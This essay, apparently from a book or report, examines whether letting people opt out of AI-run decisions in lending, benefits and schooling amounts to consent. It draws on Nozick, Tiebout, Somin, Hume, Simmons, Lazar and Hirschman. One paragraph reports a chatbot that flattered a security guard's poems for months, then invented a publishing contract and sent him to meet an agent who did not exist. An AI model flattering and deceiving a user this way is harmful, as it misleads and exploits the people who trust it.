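A bank might use software to decide small loans but let any applicant choose a loan officer instead. An applicant who thinks it is wrong for a machine to judge her trustworthiness can ask for the officer, and one who would much rather not explain his debts to a stranger can use the software. Banning automated decisions or requiring them for everyone would force one of these applicants to live by the other's views. The opt-out accommodates both, which is probably the best consent-based argument for it. Nozick jokes that critics of so much choice would prefer a town with one restaurant serving one dish.

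But Nozick's framework does not give this applicant a right to the loan officer. He distinguishes leaving a community from opting out of one of its rules while remaining a member. A small commune may refuse to exempt anyone from equal sharing, even when an exemption would be easy to arrange. It may refuse even if almost everyone wants to live communally and the dissenter has no other kind of community to join. In Nozick's view, the other members violate none of the dissenter's rights, because he has no right to their help to make his nonconformity possible. A nation, by contrast, should let people opt out of its requirements, and Nozick thinks the other citizens should bear the burden of arranging this.

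Nozick explains the difference between a commune and a nation by face-to-face contact. Members of a commune can't avoid a neighbour who breaks its rules, whereas citizens of a nation may never meet the people who live differently. A bank fits neither description well. Its borrowers never meet, so they would hardly notice if some of them dealt with a human being. But Nozick thinks private owners may regulate their own premises, so he would probably let the bank tell objectors to borrow elsewhere. California's rule that businesses must offer an opt-out or an appeal seems to go further than his theory allows. A tax office is much more like a nation, so his principle favours a human alternative at public expense, though his minimal state would run few such offices.

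### The argument from discipline

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) wanted to know how a government could find out which public services people want, not whether its authority was justified. Asking people is unreliable, because those who can enjoy a service whatever they pay have a reason to understate how much they value it. For local services, Tiebout proposed watching where people live. A family with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. By moving or staying put, they reveal what they want, much as shoppers do.

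His model has seven assumptions:

1. People have fixed preferences and move freely to the community that suits them best.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending, and act on it.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie them down, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident.
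7. Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to shed them.

Even on these assumptions, the result falls short of a perfect market. If a town's beach suits 13,000 residents, anyone else who wants to live there must settle for the next best town. Tiebout admitted that real people are neither fully informed nor fully mobile, though he thought the few existing studies showed "a surprising awareness" of differences between towns. He also treated the cost of moving as part of the cost of registering a preference. If lifeguards everywhere win higher wages and taxes rise in beach towns, a resident who doesn't care for swimming must weigh the tax saving elsewhere against the cost of moving. The higher that cost, the less anyone can infer from people's decision to stay.

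In Tiebout's model, people sort themselves among towns whose policies are already more or less set, and the towns need not improve. Tiebout raises the pressure on town governments to perform well in a footnote, remarking that a city manager whose costs are high compared with those of similar towns will soon be out of a job. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* later makes the stronger claim that competition drives out inefficient or self-serving local governments just as it drives out inefficient firms, and that new jurisdictions form to serve people whose tastes the existing ones neglect.

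Nozick reaches a similar result through his imagined worlds. An absolute monarch could not keep exploiting a world's inhabitants, because they could all move to a copy of that world without the monarch. A world is stable only if no group of its members would all be better off in a world of their own. Communities also bid for members. If a person's presence is worth 100 to several communities and one offers 60, another gains by offering 70, and the offers rise until the person receives about what they contribute.

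This helps people whom institutions want to keep. But a lender expects to lose money on an applicant it thinks will default, so no rival with the same information will compete for her business. Competition could have helped CK, whose score was actually good, only if another phone operator had used different information or read the same information more carefully.

### One vote in 60 million

The legal scholar Ilya Somin calls choosing a government by moving "foot voting" and thinks it gives people more political freedom than the ballot box does. Somin (2014) points out in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom* that one vote has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. We would not call people free to choose their religion if they had a 1 in 60 million chance of getting the one they chose. He concludes that voting gives each person only a little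 political freedom, though he does not think it worthless. A decision to move, by contrast, nearly always takes effect, at least for the person who moves.

Somin also argues that voters have little reason to study the issues, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. In a 2006 poll, only 42% of Americans could name the three branches of their federal government. People who are about to move, however, have a strong reason to find out about the place they are going. *NYU Democracy Project Article on How to "Strengthen Democracy…"* (2026), his post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that most people probably spent longer researching their last television than their last vote.

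Somin's best evidence is the migration of about a million Black Americans from the South to less oppressive states between 1880 and 1920. Most had little education, and southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant, yet they learned that conditions were better elsewhere. They did not need to know which policies explained the difference. Likewise, a loan applicant can notice that one lender treats her better than another without understanding a scoring model, but a voter choosing between two plans for regulating credit scores has to understand much more.

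The comparison only partly applies to AI-run services. A person who opts out of automated lending changes how the lender decides her case, while her vote for a candidate who promises to regulate lenders almost certainly would not. But her reason to investigate depends on how much is at stake as well as on whether her choice is decisive, and few people will spend an evening researching how a phone company approves a €10 contract.

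In *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, Somin treats choosing between private providers as a third kind of foot voting, alongside moving within a country and moving abroad. In *Free to Move*, a 2020 interview by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, he doubted that Facebook and Instagram could hold off a rival of similar quality whose moderation rules many users preferred. He recalled that people had once expected Microsoft to monopolise web browsers, and said he would rather put up with the platforms' flaws than have the federal government write their rules. He also acknowledged that he was not an expert on the internet.

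### What an operator can learn from opt-outs

A company that loses a customer often can't tell why. An opt-out is more informative, because the person has refused the software but kept the service. Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a month, and the number of applicants who ask for a loan officer rises from 200 to 2,000 after a software update. The lender has good reason to suspect the update. If a human decision costs €30 more than an automated one, the 1,800 extra requests also cost the lender €54,000 a month, so it has a motive to act.

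The lender could save that money by fixing the software, or by making the loan officers so slow that people stop asking for them. The argument from discipline works only if the lender prefers to fix the software. It probably will if unhappy applicants can easily go to a competitor. Unlike a town, which loses taxes when a resident leaves, a benefits office saves money when a claimant gives up. Departures may still alert its managers to a fault, but they don't penalize anyone for it.

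A right to leave has some benefit even when it doesn't push institutions to improve. Somin notes that even if governments chose their policies at random, people would gain from being able to pick among them. Similarly, a loan applicant who prefers a human decision gains from getting one even if the lender never looks at its opt-out figures.

### The conditions defenders attach

Defenders of exit think the right to leave must be more than nominal. They want people to have knowledge, somewhere to go, and a way to leave that does not ruin them, although they disagree about how much of each the law should secure.

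Tiebout assumes that residents have full knowledge, and concludes that policies which inform them or make it easier to move will improve the result. Nozick worries that some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, but he would not force a new community to run an information programme for adults who are thinking of joining. He might therefore have disliked the notices that California's regulations require, even though a customer who has never heard of the software can hardly have accepted it.

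Locke could assume that people who left had somewhere to go, because he believed that empty land was still available. Kukathas has to take more account of the society a leaver would enter. The abstract of his *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) lists that society among the things a right of exit depends on, along with the character of the group and the leaver's own role and status. For a borrower, the society outside is the rest of the credit market, where other lenders may well use the same score.

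Nozick recognizes that leaving also becomes harder over time. He thinks "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better answer than "If you don't like it here, leave", because a long-standing member has friends and roots in the place. He grants that the existence of America never made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. He proposes a contract under which a community compensates members when it departs from the structure they signed up to, and they can use the money to leave. Someone who opened a bank account when staff decided overdrafts, and whose overdrafts are now decided by a program, is in a similar position, but presumably few banks offer such a contract. Nozick also wants a central authority to enforce the right to leave, and he admits that the rules would get complicated when the person leaving has debts or family obligations.

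Somin argues that moving is cheaper than critics suppose. According to census data he cites, American households with incomes under $5,000 a year were twice as likely as the overall population to move between states. But he concedes that foot voting cannot protect what people can't take with them, above all land, and that protecting it will usually require other safeguards, probably including central limits on regional governments. A credit history is similar to land because it stays with the agency when the customer changes companies. Somin's reasoning therefore implies that people whom agencies score need some legal protection as well as a right to go elsewhere.

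### Children and others who cannot leave

A right to leave seems to do nothing for people who can't use it. A child cannot move out of a school district that uses software to assign places, and an adult with severe dementia cannot compare two insurers, so neither has consented by staying.

Locke replies that children are not subjects of any government. They are under their parents' authority until they reach the age of discretion, when they may choose a government for themselves. A father can't bind his son to a government, although he can leave him land on condition that the son accepts the country's laws. This keeps the argument from consent consistent by confining it to adults, but the authority of the school's software over the child must then rest on something else, such as the parents' choice or the child's interests. The argument also doesn't cover adults who will never be able to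 choose. Nozick says that children present "yet more difficult problems". He insists that somebody must make sure they learn what alternatives exist, even when their community would rather they didn't, but he leaves the details open.

JB put the objection to Somin, asking whether foot voting was really freedom for heads of households. Somin compared foot voting with voting at the ballot box. Children have little say in where their family lives, but they have even less in politics, since most places don't let people under 18 vote. Lowering the voting age to six would give each child only one vote among millions. Spouses also influence each other far more than they influence a government, and they tend to agree more with each other than with the electorate. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that voting serves children better, but it doesn't show that a child has agreed to anything.

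The argument from discipline has a better reply, because people who stay can benefit when others leave. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which updates Tiebout's model using a survey of over 500 households, starts from the observation that a minority of well-informed customers drives most competitive markets. Those customers shop around, suppliers compete for them, and everyone gets the better product. Similarly, if a town improves its school to keep families who might move, children whose parents could never afford to move also benefit.

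This works when the institution has to treat everyone alike. A town can't easily run one beach for residents who might leave and a worse one for those who won't, but a company that decides cases one at a time can give its best terms to the customers it fears losing. Somin acknowledges a version of this problem, in which governments attract mobile businesses at the expense of landowners, who cannot move their land. So how far the threat of others leaving protects people who can't leave an AI-run service depends on what the operator does to keep those others. Correcting an error in the scoring formula benefits everyone the operator scores, while hiring more loan officers for applicants who opt out benefits only those applicants.

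## The case that staying does not amount to consent

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argues against the doctrine of tacit consent that Locke had defended. He imagines a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and wakes up at sea. Nobody stops the man from leaving, but he would have to jump into the ocean and drown. Hume thought it absurd to say that this man consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. He thought it equally absurd to say that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country, when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

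Hume had another objection, which doesn't depend on poverty. People can consent by staying only if they think they have a choice, and most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their ruler. Many borrowers probably see credit scores much the same way, as a fact of life that nobody asked them about.

Still, Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, and denied only that it was common. He thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The nearest equivalent for an AI-run system is a customer who reads about a lender's software, compares it with what other lenders do, and then applies for a loan.

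### Simmons's five conditions

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, sets out what has to be true before silence counts as consent. By consent he means an intentional and voluntary act that gives someone else a right to do what they otherwise could not rightfully do. His example is a board meeting at which the chairman, Jones, proposes moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the directors have agreed, and they now have a duty to turn up on Tuesday. Their silence counts because the situation meets five conditions:

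1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

If the directors could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, the fourth condition would fail and their silence would not count as consent. The fifth would fail if Jones were also the local magistrate and sent objectors to prison. But a director who kept quiet to avoid a small loss, such as a lift to the station, would still have consented.

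### An automated loan decision under the five conditions

Suppose someone applies online for a €5,000 loan to buy a car, and the lender's software bases its decision on a credit agency's score.

The first condition fails if she doesn't know that software will decide, as with the customer whom the Austrian energy supplier rejected within about a minute. A notice would help, but she also has to understand that she is being asked to agree. Jones asked the directors a question, whereas a lender that only explains how it processes applications hasn't asked her anything.

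The second condition requires time and a known way to object. If the lender decides within a minute of the application, the applicant has no time to object unless the form itself offers the choice. The moment she submits the form could then serve as the deadline that the third condition requires. But the lender may use an updated score in October to cut her credit limit, which she had no opportunity to object to when she applied in March. Her silence in March counts as consent to the later decision only if the form made clear that it would.

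A box on the form would also satisfy the fourth condition, at least for the lender. Objecting to the agency's score would be harder, because she may never have dealt with the agency and may not know its name.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet by redesigning a form. If a loan officer would decide just as quickly and offer the same interest rate, the applicant loses nothing by refusing the software. If the officer takes three weeks and someone else buys the car, the loss is annoying but hardly disastrous. If no lender will consider her without a score, and she needs the car to keep her job, the consequences of refusing may well be extreme. Simmons admits that he can't say exactly how bad consequences must be to count as extreme.

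A lender could therefore meet the first four conditions with a well-designed web page, but whether it meets the fifth depends on the credit market and the applicant's circumstances. Two people could make the same choice on the same form and only one would have consented. Simmons mentions in a footnote that consent theorists could have allowed for "partial legitimacy", under which a government is legitimate for some of its citizens and not for others. This sounds less odd for a lender than for a country, because a lender already deals with its customers separately.

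Even valid consent might cover very little. The lender already has a right to decide whom to lend to, so the applicant's consent doesn't give it that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, assume that such established powers need no further justification. But they think any new power that automation creates, often by bringing in outside experts, does need it. They cite COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. When courts used it to help decide whom to detain before trial, its developer Northpointe gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. Likewise, a credit agency chooses which facts about an applicant count and how much. Her agreement with the lender does not obviously extend to the agency, which never asked for her consent.

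A lender might answer that its customers benefit from the software through cheaper loans, or that 80% of them approve of it in a survey. Simmons would accept neither as consent. He thinks Locke confused consenting with enjoying benefits. Enjoying benefits may create a duty of fairness or gratitude, but it does not amount to agreement. Approval is an attitude, and people can approve of an arrangement they never agreed to.

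### When other people's choices settle the matter

Simmons's conditions concern the person who stays silent. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, raises a problem that would remain even if her choice were free and well informed. He writes mainly about what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces, which connect people and shape how they deal with one another. In reply to the common defence that dissatisfied users can leave these companies, Lazar argues that sometimes enough other people will agree to an arrangement that a person ends up in the same position whatever she does. Her agreement then shows only that she would rather have the small benefit on offer than suffer the arrangement and get nothing.

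*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) explains how this happens with personal data. The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A small number had signed up for its baby shower registry, so analysts looked for distinctive patterns in what those women bought, then searched for the same patterns in everyone else's purchases. Target could then give a pregnancy score to customers who had told it nothing about a pregnancy. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them.

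Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers and asks to see their bank records so that it can find out who has recently lost a job. Only 5,000 agree. The lender also knows, for all 100,000, who has asked to move a payment date. The records of the 5,000 show the following pattern:

| Customers who shared their records | Lost a job | Did not lose a job | Share who lost a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who moved a payment date | 300 | 700 | 30% |
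| 4,000 who did not | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |

If a customer refused to share her records but once moved a payment date, the lender can estimate a 30% chance that she has lost her job, although she never told it anything about her work. Sharing her records would have added one more person to the first row and barely changed the lender's general rule. Even if she had lost her job, the figure would be 30.1%, or 301 of 1,001 people.

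Her refusal still achieves something, because it leaves the lender with only an estimate. But if she has kept her job, this uncertainty hurts her, because her bank records would have cleared her. Other customers whose records would help them will notice this too and start sharing, which makes those who still refuse look worse. She may eventually give up her records just to avoid suspicion, and it would be strange to call that free consent.

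The estimate is reliable only if the people who share their data resemble those who don't. If customers hide their records as soon as they lose a job, the lender's 30% estimate will be too low for the people who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum therefore say that a person's refusal loses value as the group that agrees becomes more representative. But a lender can apply an inaccurate rule as easily as an accurate one, so the inaccuracy doesn't give control back to the person who refuses.

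This argument is strongest against opt-outs that let people withdraw their data. It is weaker against a right to have a person decide, because an applicant who gets a loan officer instead of the software changes how the lender handles her case, whatever other applicants choose.

Lazar adds that some of what is at stake belongs to people collectively. Nobody can get a healthy public debate by leaving a social network, and one user's willingness to stay can't authorise the company to shape that debate for everyone else. He thinks the company would need the group's support to do that.

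### An alternative worth leaving for

Lazar also argues that leaving all algorithmic intermediaries would be too great a sacrifice for most people, so their staying can't show agreement to any one of them. The defence from exit therefore depends on people being able to move to another company that offers the same kind of connection. But if both companies govern their users appallingly, a choice between them gives neither any authority. Lazar concludes that staying with one company can count as consent only if the alternative uses its power for proper ends, follows proper procedures, and has the right to govern. Defenders of exit must then still explain what makes the alternative legitimate, which is the question exit was supposed to answer.

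Simmons's account suggests a weaker requirement. He argues, against the political philosopher John Rawls, that people can bind themselves to unjust institutions, just as a promise to a scoundrel still binds the person who made it. An institution can wrong others without coercing the people who consent to it. On this view, a borrower can consent to one lender even if its only rival underpays its staff, because she could go to the rival without suffering extreme harm. But if the rival discriminates against borrowers like her, she has no reasonable alternative, and Simmons and Lazar would probably agree that she does not consent by staying with the first lender.

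Lazar also points out that badly governed companies can free-ride on well-governed ones. Suppose lender B spends €2 million a year on checking its scores for errors and hearing appeals, while lender A spends nothing. When customers complain, A tells them that they could have gone to B. If staying counts as consent, A gains authority over its customers because of what B spends. Lazar thinks this is plainly unjust. He thinks it is worse where a service becomes more useful as more people join, because a badly run company can then raise the cost of running a responsible one. He suggests TikTok as an example. This further harm is probably smaller in lending, since borrowers don't gain much from having the same bank as their friends.

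Lender B's customers have only A as an alternative, which is not a reasonable one, so their decision to stay gives B no authority. Oddly, the careless lender would therefore have its customers' consent while the careful one would not. This follows from judging consent by people's alternatives, and it suggests that an operator's own conduct must count for much more than whether people can leave.

### Take it or leave it

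Lazar's last objection applies even when leaving is free and the alternatives are good. If one party writes the rules and tells everyone else to take it or leave it, the parties are not dealing with each other as equals. A right to leave protects people from interference they dislike, but it gives those who live under the rules no part in making them.

He makes a similar point about the Facebook Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks the board's decisions are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it, so he denies that it has authority to govern. An opt-out that a company designs for itself has the same weakness.

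Lazar's argument is about governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community, so it doesn't apply to every take-it-or-leave-it offer. A baker doesn't need his customers' votes to set the price of bread, and one lender among dozens seems closer to the baker than to a ruler. A credit agency is closer to a ruler if landlords, insurers and phone companies across a country all rely on its score, because it then decides in effect what counts as being trustworthy with money. The objection is therefore strongest against the agency, which people usually cannot leave.

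Lazar even sees a danger in making exit too easy, since governing well requires some central authority. Banning users for harassment achieves less if they can keep harassing people on another platform. He would rather give people ways to resist the rules without leaving.

### Who could realistically leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin examined realistic exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), a reply to liberals who, like Kukathas, would let cultural and religious groups run themselves as long as members may leave. She argued that in many patriarchal groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up expecting to defer to men, so those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. She added that many women want to stay in their community and have it treat them fairly, but a right of exit makes them choose between the two.

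Okin's point about members wanting to stay applies well to AI-run systems. A delivery rider who objects to the program that sets his pay generally wants fair pay from that company, so telling him that he may quit doesn't address his complaint. Her account of how a group shapes its members applies only weakly, because a company such as a bank doesn't raise its customers.

Stone and Mittelstadt describe how people come under automated systems without a real choice. Sometimes a single institution provides the service, as when a court uses a risk score on a defendant. Sometimes every provider in a sector uses such systems. Sometimes an alternative exists but people can't use it, as when a school without algorithmic admissions is too far away to attend. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so if legitimacy depends on consent, the same software will more often be illegitimate when it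 is used to judge them.

They also doubt that consent can be informed, partly because some people will never understand how a complex model works, even with good explanations. That standard seems too strict, since patients validly consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works.

Barocas and Nissenbaum explain why medical consent can be valid despite this ignorance. Before a patient sees a consent form for an unusual or risky treatment, doctors must persuade their peers and an ethics board that it is worth the risk. This review rules out the worst options before the patient signs. A loan applicant usually can't assume that anyone independent has checked the score in this way, so her ignorance matters more.

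Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent could at best make low-risk systems legitimate, because people can reasonably do without a service that matters little to them. An opt-out would then be a plausible justification for a music recommender but a poor one for tenant-screening software. For higher-stakes systems, they are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, meaning procedures that give the people concerned equal influence over how an institution uses the system.

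### Choices that software has already shaped

All these objections concern whether people are free to get what they want, and assume that they know what that is. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can weaken a choice earlier, while people are still working out what they want. Ji takes "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it to mean consciously facing a choice that will change one's life and can't easily be reversed, rather than opting out. She contrasted it with drifting, in which people make small decisions without noticing that they are committing themselves to a course.

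Ji opens with the example of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent in his town. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made everything up. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

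The guard's story is mostly about deception, which ordinary ideas about consent already cover. Ji's more distinctive claim is that the appearance of choice can mislead even when the system gives no false information and offers plenty of options. Suppose a school's software ranks careers for a sixteen-year-old, with accounting first and music ninth. She may choose accounting freely and believe the idea was hers, even though the ranking made music look unrealistic before she had thought about it. If the school also let her decline the software, her decision to keep using it would be weak evidence of consent, because the software has helped form the preferences she uses to judge it.

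Ji acknowledges that families and teachers also influence what children think they can become, but argues that AI is distinctive because it can turn a slow and uncertain process of finding out what one values into a quick, closed path. The argument is conceptual, and Ji does not measure how often this happens. It has little bearing on a €10 phone contract and matters most in education and careers, where people are least likely to have settled aims.

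### Missing consent and laundered legitimacy

Hume, Simmons and Okin argue that people who stay often haven't consented, or that their freedom to leave is not real. Their arguments don't depend on the claim that the option to leave makes bad power look good. Lazar's objections also concern what that option can justify, although his free-riding lender comes close to using it to make its power look good when it answers complaints by pointing to its rival. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that institutions can acquire a "veneer of legitimacy", but they blame researchers who study whether the public accepts automated systems instead of whether those systems deserve acceptance.

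Bietti's argument in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020) is much closer to the laundering charge. Online platforms treat a click on "I agree" as permission for profiling and targeted advertising, and the law largely allows this. Bietti argues that clearer notices would not solve the problem, because the moral force of a click depends on the conditions under which people click, including the platform's power over them. The platform therefore gains a licence that users were not in a position to grant.

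Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make a related argument that the right to an explanation of automated decisions in European law is too hard to use. They observe that even requesting one's own data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders do it effectively. An explanation may also fail to reveal discrimination, which often shows only when someone compares the results for many people. They warn that such rights give "the illusion that something has been done", and that online consent has already become a formality that validates whatever the company does. An opt-out at the bottom of a long privacy notice could easily become the same kind of formality.

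According to Barocas and Nissenbaum, institutions benefit because once people have consented, or merely failed to refuse, almost any use of their data becomes permissible, and nobody has to judge whether the use itself is acceptable. Corren similarly argues that consent mechanisms often give companies unchecked power to regulate. On these accounts, consent changes what regulators and companies feel obliged to examine, and it could do so even if customers remained cynical about it.

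A critic can show that consent is missing by examining the notice, the deadline and the consequences of refusing. The charge of laundering, that a useless opt-out improves a system's reputation, needs more evidence. The history of privacy law that Edwards and Veale, and Barocas and Nissenbaum, draw on makes the charge plausible, but neither pair compares people's opinions of a system with and without such an opt-out.

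### Whether a better exit would produce consent

Defenders of exit can accept most of these criticisms but conclude only that exits need to be better. People who don't know about the software can be told about it, and refusing can be made easier where it is too hard. The corresponding position about states is called *reformist consent*. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* accepts that tacit consent must be knowing and voluntary, and finds that people give such consent only in unusual cases, which reformers want to make common.

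An early version of the idea appears in Plato's *Crito*, where the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who comes of age and dislikes the city may leave with his property, so those who stay have agreed to obey. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's view, because Athens at least presented its citizens with a choice. He also discusses Joseph Tussman, who argued that a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative is unpleasant. Simmons grants that a formal procedure could satisfy his first three conditions, and that a state could help poor people emigrate. But emigrants can't take their homes, friends and families with them, and he suspects that for most people this loss is so great that no procedure could turn staying into consent.

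That difficulty mostly disappears when the institution is a lender, because an applicant can ask for a loan officer without losing her friends. Suppose a lender asks every applicant on the form whether software or a person should decide, and the charges and waiting time are the same either way. Those who choose the software have plausibly consented to its use, and Hume and Simmons would have little to object to.

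Two recent defences of tacit consent have weaker requirements. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, argues that it is reasonable to presume people have actually consented unless evidence shows otherwise. This works badly where a company has told people nothing, because they would have to disprove an agreement they didn't know about. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than as living somewhere. This is an improvement for people who stay and complain, such as CK, who took her dispute to court and so clearly did not consent on this definition. But a lack of complaints still means little if complaining is difficult or people don't know what to complain about.

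The reformers' reply does not answer every objection. A perfect opt-out form wouldn't stop a lender from inferring facts about people who withhold their data, or give those people a say over a credit agency's rules. Reformers also need standards for how fast, affordable and accurate the human alternative must be for a choice to be free. Those standards can't come from the consent of the people choosing, because their consent counts only once the standards are met. If a regulator sets them, much of the system's legitimacy will depend on the regulator's authority and judgment.

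The applicant's choice would still matter within those limits, because it could justify using the software on her in particular. That may be enough for a small loan when another lender is available. A score that decides who can rent a home across a whole city would need much more justification, even if every tenant had agreed to it.

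## The case that an opt-out weakens pressure for reform

An opt-out could meet all of Simmons's conditions for consent and still make things worse for the people who don't use it, because those who leave may be the ones who would otherwise have forced the operator to fix the system. This worry comes from Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which he wrote partly to persuade economists that complaint and protest, which he called "voice", deserve as much attention as competition. In a follow-up article (Hirschman 1980), he decided that he had been too timid in recommending voice.

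### How institutions decline and recover

Hirschman observes that every firm, public service and organisation lapses from time to time, often by accident, and that managers could repair many of these lapses. He asks how managers learn that something has gone wrong and why they would correct it. Customers can leave, which he calls exit, and managers then look for the cause of the lost revenue. Customers can also use what he calls voice, by complaining to the managers or to someone with power over the managers.

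Exit helps a firm improve only if some customers stay. If they all left at the first lapse, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix the problem. Hirschman thought a firm needs some alert customers, whose departure shows that something is wrong, and some inert ones, whose money keeps it going while it recovers. Up to this point he agrees with defenders of exit, who also expect a well-informed minority to protect everyone else.

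But Hirschman contrasts the detail in a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A supplier may not notice that its customers are unhappy if they move between several equally bad suppliers, because each one gains customers as fast as it loses them. This could easily happen among lenders that all buy the same credit score.

He thinks voice is most valuable when suppliers are still working out how to provide a service, as with day care for small children in the early 1970s. An office that has just automated its benefits decisions is probably in the same position. Its managers may first learn from claimants that the software misreads irregular wages or shared custody of a child.

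Voice usually takes more time and effort than leaving, and the result is less certain, so people who can leave easily will often do that instead. Hirschman also thought of voice as a skill people develop through use. If they can always leave, they may never learn to complain effectively.

### The Nigerian railways and the public schools

Hirschman developed the theory to explain why Nigeria's state railway, which he studied in the 1960s, performed badly even on long routes that should have suited trains. Peanuts, for example, travelled about 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports, and trucks took much of this traffic. Hirschman came to believe that the competition had made the railway worse, though most economists would have expected it to make the railway improve.

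Shippers who might have campaigned for a better railway hired trucks instead. The railway's managers could tolerate the lost revenue because they expected the national treasury to cover it. Angry shippers with no other way to move their crops would have worried them more, because reform required politically difficult changes to how the railway was run. Some people in Nigeria still complained even though trucks were available. According to Adelman, Hirschman's field notes from 1966 were full of farmers' grievances about freight rates.

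Hirschman's other main case is the public school. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools if they can. Losing pupils may prompt the school to make some effort, but the school also loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it. Hirschman was replying to the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents vouchers to spend at a school of their choice. Hirschman later described Tiebout's model of people choosing among towns, together with Friedman's proposal, as "the perfect expression of the economist's bias against voice".

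In both cases, the institution could survive losing customers because it had public money. The theory therefore implies that exit weakens reform when managers hardly notice departures but would have had to respond to complaints, not that it always does. This description fits a commercial lender poorly, because the lender loses interest payments whenever a borrower leaves. A benefits office saves money when a claimant gives up, so it fits even better than the Nigerian railway does.

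### Why the most demanding customers leave first

A price rise first drives away the customers who thought the product barely worth buying, but Hirschman argued that a drop in quality may first drive away those who valued it most. Suppose a public school cuts its science teaching. One family would pay €3,000 a year to avoid the cut and another only €300. If a private school with good science teaching costs €2,000 a year, the first family leaves and the second stays, so the public school loses the parents with the stronger motive to complain.

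How much a family would pay also depends on its income. A poor family may care just as much about science but be unable to afford €2,000, so the people who remain are not all indifferent. But they may have less time and fewer contacts to help them get a complaint heard.

This pattern requires an alternative that is better but costs more. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the most demanding customers stay longest. When an excellent private school starts to decline, for example, parents may have nowhere better to send their children, so they stay and press the head teacher to improve it. Hirschman concluded that good services tend to recover more easily than mediocre ones, which widens the gap between them.

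A good human alternative to an AI-run system may weaken the pressure for reform more than a poor one would, even though it is plainly better for the people who use it. If caseworkers decide more accurately than the software but take longer, the most demanding claimants will probably switch to them and stop pressing for better software. If the caseworkers are slow and no more accurate, those claimants will stay with the software and keep complaining about it.

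### The lazy monopoly

Hirschman thought the managers of some monopolies mainly want a quiet life, whereas the usual worry is that a monopoly will exploit its customers for profit. A monopolist who wanted profit would keep the most demanding customers and charge them more. The managers of what he called a lazy monopoly are glad to see those customers go, because the rest put up with poor service. A little competition therefore makes these managers more comfortable. His examples include electricity companies in Latin America, whose most demanding customers gave up on them and installed their own generators. He thought this kind of domination could last longer than the greedier kind because it is "both unambitious and escapable".

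Managers may even encourage their critics to leave. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had often been happy for opponents to go into exile. For a time, Colombia paid its former presidents in US dollars if they lived abroad and the same number of pesos if they stayed at home, when a dollar was worth between five and ten pesos. Hirschman's follow-up article similarly suggests that Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of Cubans emigrate because he wanted little dissent but did not want an all-powerful secret police.

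Hirschman also suggests in the article that emigration spared nineteenth-century Europe much unrest. He cites J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy before the First World War, which found more labour militancy and more socialist votes in provinces that few people left. MacDonald explained the difference by how people held and farmed the land, so emigration may not be the reason the other provinces were quieter.

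Hirschman himself warns that freedom to leave doesn't always reduce protest. Many Cubans thought they could live happily in Miami, but few people in a country such as Japan would have considered emigrating, so permission to go would have done little to quieten critics there. Likewise, an opt-out that claimants find useless or frightening won't draw many critics away from an automated system.

### Loyalty and the threat to leave

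Loyalty slows the departures that worry Hirschman. People attached to an organisation tend to stay longer after it gets worse and to spend that time trying to improve it, especially if they think they have some influence. Loyalty is most useful where a similar organisation is easy to join, because without loyalty the most dissatisfied members would leave almost at once.

Hirschman thought managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so he did not want to lock people in. He also thought a loyal member's threat to leave carries particular weight, because such a person would not leave lightly. Voice therefore works best when people can leave but are reluctant to.

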